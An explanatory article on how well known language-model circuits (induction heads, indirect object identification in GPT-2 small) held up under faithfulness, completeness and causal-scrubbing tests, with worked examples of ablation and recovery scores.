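# How complete the best-known language model circuits proved when they were tested

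## What is a circuit in a language model, and what would a complete account of one be?

A circuit in a language model is a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or picking the right name at the end of a sentence. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the detailed workings of an opaque model. The best-known circuits are those for induction, indirect object identification, greater-than and docstring completion. They come from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and from models with two to four layers.

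### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The surname "Dursley" can enter a model as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. Much of the work on circuits therefore measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

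The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

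Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position it computes three vectors from the residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to determine how much information to take from each, giving more weight to closer matches. It then uses those weights to average the values, which hold the information to be moved, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, with a non-linear step in the middle, so it moves no information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

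Each component reads a sum, so researchers can split its input into the separate contributions of all the components before it. This lets them draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge connects one node's output to the input of a later node. Edges can skip layers because whatever an early head writes stays in the stream for later components to read. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) represents GPT-2 small as a graph whose nodes are 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's graph, and everything outside it is the complement.

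The graph's level of detail varies between studies. Some researchers give each attention head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a head at each token position as a separate node, so the same head can be in the circuit at one position and outside it at another.

### Four behaviours

Induction is the continuation of a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the next token should be "ley". Elhage and colleagues explain this with two attention heads. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and writes the information that it was "urs". A head in the next layer, called the induction head, uses this information as a key. Its query at the second "urs" matches that key, so it attends to "ley" and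 copies it to the output. In the graph, the explanation is two nodes and an edge from the output of the first to the key input of the second. The mechanism needs no knowledge of names or English, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Their example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Predicting whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause solves the task. A corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but replaces the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no longer a single right answer.

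In the greater-than task, also studied in GPT-2 small, the model completes a year. A typical prompt is "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 41 is a sensible continuation. Because many tokens are correct, a test has to compare the total probability of the numbers above 41 with the total probability of those at or below 41.

Docstring completion comes from a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLP layers. A docstring is the text that documents a function in the Python programming language, and it often lists the function's arguments in order. A short prompt of this type is:

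`def save(self, name, size, path): """Save a file. :param name: its title :param size: in bytes :param`

The next token should be "path", the first argument that the docstring has not yet covered.

### Why a circuit cannot run alone

To test whether a circuit can produce a behaviour on its own, researchers run the whole model with a substitute for each activation (output value) in the complement. They can't strictly run the circuit alone, because its later heads read the residual stream, which is the sum of everything that came before, including the complement's outputs. Deleting a component from that sum means setting its output to zero, which is itself a substitute value. Replacing activations in this way is called ablation, or knockout, and three forms of it are common.

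| Ablation | Substitute value | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The component's whole contribution, even the part that never changes | Nothing |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies within the reference set | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt, often a corrupted one | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |

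Suppose a head writes two facts on the Mary and John prompt, that a name comes next and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation over prompts with many different names averages out "Mary" but keeps the fact that a name comes next. Resampling from the prompt about Alice, Tom and Kate also keeps that fact, but replaces "Mary" with one of those three names. Under mean or resample ablation, the complement therefore still tells the circuit that a name comes next. A circuit that passes such a test explains how the model chooses between names, but may contain nothing that explains why the model outputs a name at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

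The results of mean ablation depend a good deal on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names. In ordinary IOI prompts one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is the main clue to the answer. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed the same.

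None of the three substitutes is neutral. Zero ablation removes a component's usual average output, which later components may depend on as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy in practice. Mean ablation can supply a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. Resampling always supplies a value that the component produces on some prompt, but that value carries information about the wrong prompt, which can push the answer in a particular wrong direction.

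Researchers can also ablate edges instead of nodes. Ablating a node changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them. Miller and colleagues found that such choices considerably change the score of the same circuit.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit, which much later work also uses. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit performs about as well as the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

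A faithful circuit can still omit half of a mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing only the first chain would get a perfect score for faithfulness. The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit to contain every component that the model uses for the task. Researchers test for this by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and comparing their performance. In this example, the test shows that the circuit is incomplete, because removing the first chain leaves the circuit empty while the full model still answers correctly through the second chain.

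A complete circuit would have to perform like the full model whichever set of its nodes was removed from both. A circuit of 20 nodes has more than a million such sets, so in practice researchers test a sample. One set that makes the circuit and the model perform differently is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete, but failing to find one in the sample doesn't prove that it is complete. Parallel chains do occur in practice, since GPT-2 small has heads that take over the work of others when those are ablated.

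A circuit should also be minimal. The full model is trivially faithful and complete, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out what the task does not require. If a circuit contains both redundant chains, removing one node from the first changes nothing, because the second can still do the task. The test for minimality therefore removes the second chain before checking whether removing the node impairs performance. A node passes if it matters under some such condition, even if the full model could do the task without it.

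### Which components matter, and what they compute

Rai and colleagues divide the study of a circuit into two questions: which components are responsible for a behaviour, and how those components implement it. Most published scores bear only on the first. When researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the components inside it still run with their original weights. The faithfulness score would therefore be the same even if researchers had misidentified the function of every head, for example by labelling a head that copies names as one that detects repetitions.

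Evidence that a component matters does not establish what it does, so claims about function need their own evidence. To test whether certain heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the model's internal vectors for name tokens through the heads' weight matrices and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on a two-layer model, first considers an experiment in which the induction heads' keys depend on one particular first-layer head and on nothing else from the prompt. Success would show that this head matters, but not that it passes on the previous token, as its label implies. The post therefore describes a stricter test, which keeps only the head's contribution from the preceding position and takes its attention weights from an unrelated text. If the label is right, the model's prediction should survive this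 change too.

This experiment uses causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be resampled, or swapped for values from other prompts, without changing the model's behaviour. A more specific explanation allows more resampling, which makes the test harder. By that standard, a complete account of a circuit would name every component the model uses and describe each one precisely enough that everything irrelevant under the description could be resampled without changing the behaviour.

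### Two ways to compute recovery

Results usually come as a percentage of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the usual formula is

recovery = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (model's logit difference)

Suppose that the full model gives "Mary" a logit 4.0 higher than "John". If the gap is 3.0 with the complement ablated, recovery is 75%. A gap of −0.4 means that "John" outranks "Mary", and recovery is −10%. A gap of 5.0 gives a recovery of 125%. Recovery can exceed 100% because some components of the full model reduce the gap. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and a circuit without such heads can produce a larger gap than the full model does. A circuit with 125% recovery is as far from faithful as one with 75%. The formula uses only the two names' logits, so a circuit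 could recover 100% and still rank "the" above both.

For behaviours without a fixed pair of answers, such as induction in ordinary text, researchers use the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many predictions, so lower is better. The formula is

recovery = 100 × (ablated loss − circuit loss) / (ablated loss − model loss)

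where the ablated loss is a baseline from a run in which the mechanism under study is disabled. Let the model's loss be 2.0 and the ablated loss 2.5. A circuit with a loss of 2.1 recovers 0.4 of the 0.5 at stake, or 80%. With a loss of 2.6 it scores −20%: half a mechanism can do worse than none, for instance when a head still copies confidently but from the wrong place. With a loss of 1.95 it scores 110%, which means that something in the complement was hurting the predictions on those particular texts.

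Researchers choose the baseline, and their choice can make a circuit look more complete than it is. In the induction post, the baseline is the loss when only the induction heads run on a different text, which keeps the gap between the baseline and the full model's loss small. In the invented example, a harsher ablation might raise the baseline from 2.5 to 4.0. The circuit's loss would still be 2.1, but its recovery would rise from 80% to 95%.

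## How much of induction does the standard induction-head account explain?

In the standard two-head account of induction, from Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head supplies the keys for an induction head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that this mechanism, or something close to it, produces most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, with no change to its weights. They measured this improvement by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th.

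"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour, because tracing a mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models than in two-layer ones. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition doesn't specify where the head gets its keys and queries. The paper also suggests that in larger models the same heads match loosely, so that the current token only has to resemble an earlier one. Such a head could help to translate a sentence word by word.

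"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" drew its evidence from 34 models, followed through training, and from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The paper rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but as medium and correlational for large models.

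This did not settle how accurate the account of the mechanism was or how much in-context learning depended on it. Later in 2022, Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to examine the mechanism.

### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research requires a hypothesis to consist of two graphs and a map between them. One graph represents the model's computation, and the other, which is smaller, represents the features that the model supposedly computes. The map pairs each node of the smaller graph with a node of the model's graph. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired part of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour.

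Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and determines whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two results, and node C is irrelevant. The test then has five steps:

1. The researchers rewrite the model so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The rewritten model computes the same function, but different paths can now receive different inputs.
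2. They draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). Its correct answer is the one that counts for the loss.
3. Starting from the output, they swap the input behind each relevant node for a random one with the same feature. For D, (1, 9, 2) can replace (5, 6, 7), because both contain a number above 3 in the first two places.
4. They do the same for the nodes that feed D, now matching the replacement. The first number in (1, 9, 2) is not above 3, so A may receive any input whose first number is also 3 or less. Irrelevant nodes such as C receive an input with no restriction at all.
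5. They run the rewritten model on this mixture of inputs, compute the loss, and average over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should not change. If the model uses a path that the hypothesis omits, the swaps destroy information carried along that path, and the loss rises. The most detailed hypothesis that Redwood tested was about a model that checks brackets, and a single run of that test combined as many as 51 different inputs.

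The induction hypotheses were simpler because they mostly concerned which paths matter. Redwood paired each text with one other text. The paths that mattered under the hypothesis received the real text, and every other path into the induction heads received the other text.

### The standard account recovers 35%

The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Redwood used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads, numbering layers and heads from zero. The texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Redwood scored only predictions made after certain tokens, chosen because repetition in the text helps predict what follows them, beyond what word-pair frequencies would give. The selection didn't depend on the token that came next, so the sample also included cases where repeating the earlier continuation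 would be a mistake. A good hypothesis therefore had to explain when the model uses induction as well as how it copies.

The loss rose from 0.160 in the intact model to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on the other text, leaving an increase of 0.053 to explain. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 85% to 81%.

The standard account makes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs. The values come only from the token encodings, because the head copies the token it attends to. So do the queries, because the head searches for the current token. The keys come only from what the previous-token head takes from the preceding position. Redwood tested each claim on its own, with the other two inputs computed from the real text, and then tested all three together.

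| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All three | Loss with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Refinement 1: all first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from the other text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Refinement 2: keys and queries use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Refinement 3: four first-layer heads run intact | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
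| Refinement 4: three of those heads act as if attending only to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 0.167 |

The last column converts recovery into loss. For the standard account, 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053 gives about 0.194, so the model predicts only slightly better than it does with the induction heads disabled. Tested separately, the three claims reduce recovery by 10, 49 and 21 percentage points. If these reductions added up, the joint test would recover 20%. It recovers 35%, which suggests that the errors partly overlap.

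The account of the copying step held up best. The previous-token head, the most distinctive element of the account, also did reasonably well as a source of keys, even though its attention weights came from an unrelated text. The account failed mainly on the queries, because induction heads use much more than the identity of the current token to determine where to attend. Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 induction paper to guess the joint result, and their guesses were roughly right, so at least some specialists already regarded the two-head account as a simplification.

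### What the refinements add

First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. An induction head that learns to copy tokens can be expected to adapt to this, so in the first refinement Redwood let every first-layer head contribute to the induction heads, but only through the current position and, for the keys, the preceding one. The attention weights still came from the other text, so the hypothesis was that the induction heads don't depend on how first-layer attention varies with context. Joint recovery rose from 35% to 62%.

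Redwood's second refinement widened the range of positions, letting keys and queries draw on the current token and the two before it. Two matching tokens are better evidence of a repetition than one, and in the passage about the Dursleys, both "D" and "urs" match when the name appears again. The change raised joint recovery to 76%. Of the sets of positions Redwood tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

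Part of what remained came from three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to earlier copies of the current token for many of the tokens in the sample. When a text mentions "Democratic" several times, for example, head 0.2 attends to all of those places. Attention weights taken from another text don't match these positions, because the copies are elsewhere. The third refinement ran these three heads and the previous-token head on the real text without restriction, and recovered 91% of the loss.

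That was the highest joint recovery of the series, but the hypothesis had become vaguer, because with four heads running intact the test could no longer detect an error about what those heads do. Redwood wanted a hypothesis that made more claims and so allowed more drastic swaps.

The fourth refinement uses the fact that heads in the first layer read only token encodings, so attending to an earlier copy of a token has the same result as attending to the token itself. For the queries, Redwood split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what it would be if they attended only to the current token, and a remainder. When Redwood swapped the remainder for its value on the other text, the queries still recovered 97%. The keys fell back to 91%, because the previous-token head again used attention weights from the other text. Joint recovery was 86%, five points lower than before, but the hypothesis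 now specified what the three heads contribute.

The introduction to Redwood's detailed post gives 89% instead. This figure comes from a fifth refinement, described in the appendix, which accounts for exceptions in the previous-token head's behavior. After "a" or "an" and after certain quotation marks, the head doesn't attend to the preceding token in its usual way, and it also behaves differently at full stops and at the word "to". When Redwood sorted positions into typical and atypical and swapped attention weights only within each class, the keys recovered 94% and the whole hypothesis 89%. Redwood calls this version clearly somewhat wrong because it treats different exceptions as one kind.

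The fuller account of these two induction heads involves several recent tokens and the whole first layer, whereas the standard account has a single head and a single edge. The fuller account is still incomplete: it recovers 86% of the 0.053, leaving about 0.007 missing, much of it because the previous-token head varies its attention in ways that the hypothesis ignores. These figures come from one small model and from tokens chosen to favour induction. Redwood reports lower recovery when the test covers all tokens.

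### Balanced brackets, and a score of 72% that loses to a constant guess

Redwood ran the same kind of test on a three-layer model that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The task has a known solution, which makes it easier to write a complete hypothesis. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and if, counting from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The model classified 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

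The broad hypothesis, that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the totals while head 2.1 checks the running count, recovered 88%. Recovery rose to 93% when Redwood added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. It fell when the hypothesis also specified how the heads obtain this information. Recovery was 88% with the inputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified, 84% with those of head 2.1, and 72% with both.

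That final figure, 72%, corresponds to a loss of 1.22, and a commenter on the post points out that a constant guess would do better. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, or a recovery of about 87% on Redwood's scale. The commenter first gives the final result as 80%, but later gives it as 72%, which matches the table in the post.

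This scale tends to give high percentages because its zero point is a high loss. Redwood set 0% at 4.30, the loss that results from shuffling the model's outputs among the strings. The loss is that high because the model is extremely confident, so its shuffled outputs are often confidently wrong. Percentages on this scale are not comparable with those from the induction test, where the baseline only disables two heads.

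The detailed hypothesis still captured something real, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%. Redwood argues in the comment that the scrubbed model is overconfident and that rescaling its outputs would probably bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. But Redwood concedes that the post should have included the comparison.

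### Where causal scrubbing can mislead

A wrong hypothesis can get a high score. The first version of the bracket hypothesis recovered 88% although it omitted the check that the string starts with an opening bracket. Strings that start with a closing bracket but have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets are fairly rare, so swaps based on the wrong feature usually had little effect on performance. If two features always coincide in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them.

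Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such errors in small programs whose workings they knew. Causal scrubbing did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. When they tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, the loss was higher the more of the computation a hypothesis got wrong. But they also constructed cases in which a false hypothesis recovered the program's full performance.

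One of these programs adds up a list whose last element is either 1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake, so its answers are always 2 too high. Causal scrubbing tests the false hypothesis that the last element has no effect by replacing that element at random. Half the time the replacement is identical and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases 1 turns into −1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter −1 turns into 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so recovery is 100%.

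*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this cancellation and advises researchers to examine the loss on individual examples. Cancellation is most likely in models that perform poorly on the task, because swaps have more room to improve some answers by accident. Redwood had described a related problem. Some components inhibit a mechanism where it doesn't apply, and on prompts where it does apply they only reduce performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out can overstate how much the mechanism contributes and hide the fact that it also omits components that help.

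Scheurer and colleagues also warn about hypotheses that are true but vague. If a hypothesis treats part of a model as one step that sorts a list, it will pass whatever sorting method the model uses, even one very different from the one the researcher has in mind. Dividing the step into smaller ones makes the test sensitive to the method. However, more detail can raise the score for a bad reason. In the bracket study, one hypothesis about head 2.1 recovered 77%, and a more specific version, which drew parts of the head's input from separate strings, recovered 84%. Redwood concluded that the separate draws had merely diluted misleading signals, and didn't regard the gain as legitimate.

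In reply to the critique, a Redwood author suggested treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive one very demanding prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but a false hypothesis can still make a true prediction. The author also proposed a stricter version in which an adversary chooses the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows. Scheurer's group agreed that this would catch their main examples, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

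Another commenter argued for comparing the outputs of the scrubbed and original models directly, for instance with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Swaps that change the outputs would then count against a hypothesis even if the average loss stayed the same. Redwood preferred the average loss because models contain random interference between features, which a good explanation of why a model performs well need not reproduce. The commenter replied that a component with no net effect on one set of texts might matter on another. The right choice depends on the purpose, because an explanation of a model's average performance on given data can leave out effects that cancel out, but an explanation of its mechanism has to include them.

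Other limits of causal scrubbing can make a sound hypothesis hard to test. The method allows a swap only when two inputs match exactly on a feature, so it handles continuous quantities badly. It also needs enough inputs that share the feature, and for long texts there may be none.

Redwood's researchers also came to doubt that they could interpret intermediate scores. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He recalled them loosely as 20% and 50%, lower than the 35% and 72% in the posts. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct if it had scored, for example, 95%. With lower scores, he could not tell whether an explanation was good enough for practical use or so incomplete that it was worthless. In a later review, he described the project's main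 contribution as negative results, including that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. Redwood abandoned interpretability research within months because of those results. Another participant in the discussion replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

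Even a perfect description of the mechanism wouldn't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on it. Later researchers have tested this by ablating induction heads and comparing the damage with that from ablating random heads. The answer depends heavily on what counts as in-context learning.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that induction heads play a causal role in plain copying, but the strength of the effect varied between models. All eight of the small open models it covered had a head with a strong induction pattern. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978 for matching repeated tokens, where a random head would score about 0.011. The experiment zeroed that head's output and measured how well the model could still complete copied sequences. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, this did clearly more damage than ablating any of 24 random heads.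 In GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not statistically significant. Removing a single head may understate the role of induction heads as a group, since other heads can take over. Zeroing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head, but the comparison is uneven because an entire MLP layer is much larger than one head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a broader measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The paper reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads appears to increase in-context learning by this measure. Some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary knowledge of language and from earlier text. When an ablation damages the ordinary prediction, the earlier text makes more of a difference, and the score rises. A change in the score therefore doesn't measure only the ablated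 head's contribution.

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more specifically to mean performing a task after a few examples in the prompt. Some of these tasks require only copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) contrasts them with abstractive tasks, in which the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model has to produce "Cairo", which a head that copies earlier tokens exactly can't supply.

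Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested another candidate, function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To identify these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts for one task and insert the average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each model on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, while replacing the outputs of up to 20% of the heads with their averages.

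When Yin and Steinhardt first ablated induction heads, accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, as earlier studies had found. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have high function vector scores. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap, yet the function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, accuracy then fell about as much as it did with random heads. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

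On the loss-based measure, induction heads instead mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head had no more effect than ablating random heads. The evidence therefore supports the 2022 claim better for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured than for learning a task from examples, and supports it least for few-shot learning in larger models.

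Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads. Early in training, these heads have high induction scores, which fall as their function vector scores rise. No head made the opposite change. This could explain why induction heads and in-context learning emerge together during training, even if other heads are mainly responsible for few-shot performance later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps a model learn the function vector mechanism that replaces it.

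## How did the indirect object identification circuit score on its authors' own tests?

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification, compared with two in the standard account of induction. They claim the circuit finds all the names in the prompt, discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. On the prompt about Mary and John, it would find "Mary", "John" and "John", discard "John", and answer "Mary". They tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and acknowledged that it "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

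### Seven classes of head

The table lists the heads by layer and by number within the layer, both counted from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the last clause, here John.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", they record that the preceding token was "John". |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", they attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat. |
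| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | They give the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first. |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, they pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John". |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, they attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | They lower the logit of the name they attend to. |
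| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They take over the output of the name if the name movers fail. |

The circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% instead, because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to the circuit at only one position. A 16-token prompt has about 2,300 such pairs.

In a 2022 workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads, also in seven classes. They did not explain the difference. They acknowledge that they chose the eight backup heads arbitrarily, keeping those with an effect above 2%, so the exact total depends partly on that cut-off.

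### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching, which measures the direct effect of one head on a later component, such as another head's query. They first ran the model on an ordinary prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the ordinary run, but replaced the head's output with its output from the other prompt, held all other heads at their ordinary values, and recorded the resulting query. In a final run, they inserted this query and let the rest of the model run normally. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the connection mattered.

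This led first to the three name movers, which on average give 59% of their attention to the right name. In the test for copying names, each succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

One step further back are the S-inhibition heads, which shape the name movers' queries. Their output carries two signals: which name is the repeated one, and where its first occurrence is. To separate the two, Wang's team replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered prompts. In some of these prompts a signal pointed to the wrong name or position, and in others the names were unrelated to the original ones. The logit difference that resulted was close to

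2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and "name" is 1 for the original, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly tell the name movers which place in the sentence to avoid, a detail missing from the three-step algorithm.

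The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their output reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing the names while keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

There is less evidence for what these earlier heads do than for what the name movers do. On random tokens, most of them show the attention patterns that their labels imply, but the researchers did not have time to check the mechanism in the weights. Induction heads copy the token they attend to in the standard account, but here they serve as pointers to a position. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are "fuzzy" members of their classes, with less focused attention, and they act mainly on the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

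### What 87% means in logits

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over prompts that contained three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each template and token position. Heads in the circuit kept their real output only at the token position where they belong to the circuit, and the MLP layers ran as usual. The prompts came from 15 templates, each with the names in either order, filled in from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects.

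Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. The faithfulness gap is then

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

which is 13% of 3.56, so recovery is 87%.

At the average logit difference, the full model makes "Mary" 35 times as probable as "John", and the circuit makes it 22 times as probable. If these were the only possible answers, the probability of "Mary" would be 97.2% in the full model and 95.7% in the circuit. The circuit still strongly favors the right name, but its logit difference is 0.46 lower, which reduces the odds by more than a third.

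Across 100,000 prompts, the full model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, which the score does not count.

### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

To be complete, the circuit has to stay close to the model when both lose the same heads. Formally, for every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

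|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

should be small, where *C* ∖ *K* means the circuit without the heads in *K*. If *K* is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so the researchers looked for bad ones in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They also removed each whole class of heads, since a model with spare components might still perform the task without a class that the circuit needs. Finally, they ran a greedy search, which builds a subset one head at a time. At each step, the search picks ten random candidates from the heads still in the circuit and removes the one whose removal raises the score most. They ran the search ten times and kept the five subsets with the highest scores.

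The random subsets and the whole classes produced only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly seven times the gap with no heads removed and 87% of the model's original logit difference. That percentage matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence. A subset would score about this high if, for example, the model's logit difference in favor of "Mary" were still 3.3 while the circuit's had shrunk to 0.2.

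Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing, because the greedy subsets usually mixed heads from several classes. The smallest of the four subsets they list consists of both previous-token heads, induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7. All four contain at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the model may have other ways to detect a repeated name when these heads are removed. But four subsets are weak evidence for that, and removing either class on its own did not produce a large score.

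The three searches also differ in how much a good result shows. Ten random subsets out of 67 million are too few to show much about the worst case, and removing whole classes can only reveal gaps that follow the researchers' own classification. The greedy search doesn't rely on randomly chosen subsets or on that classification, but it also tests only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, so the true maximum could be above 3.09.

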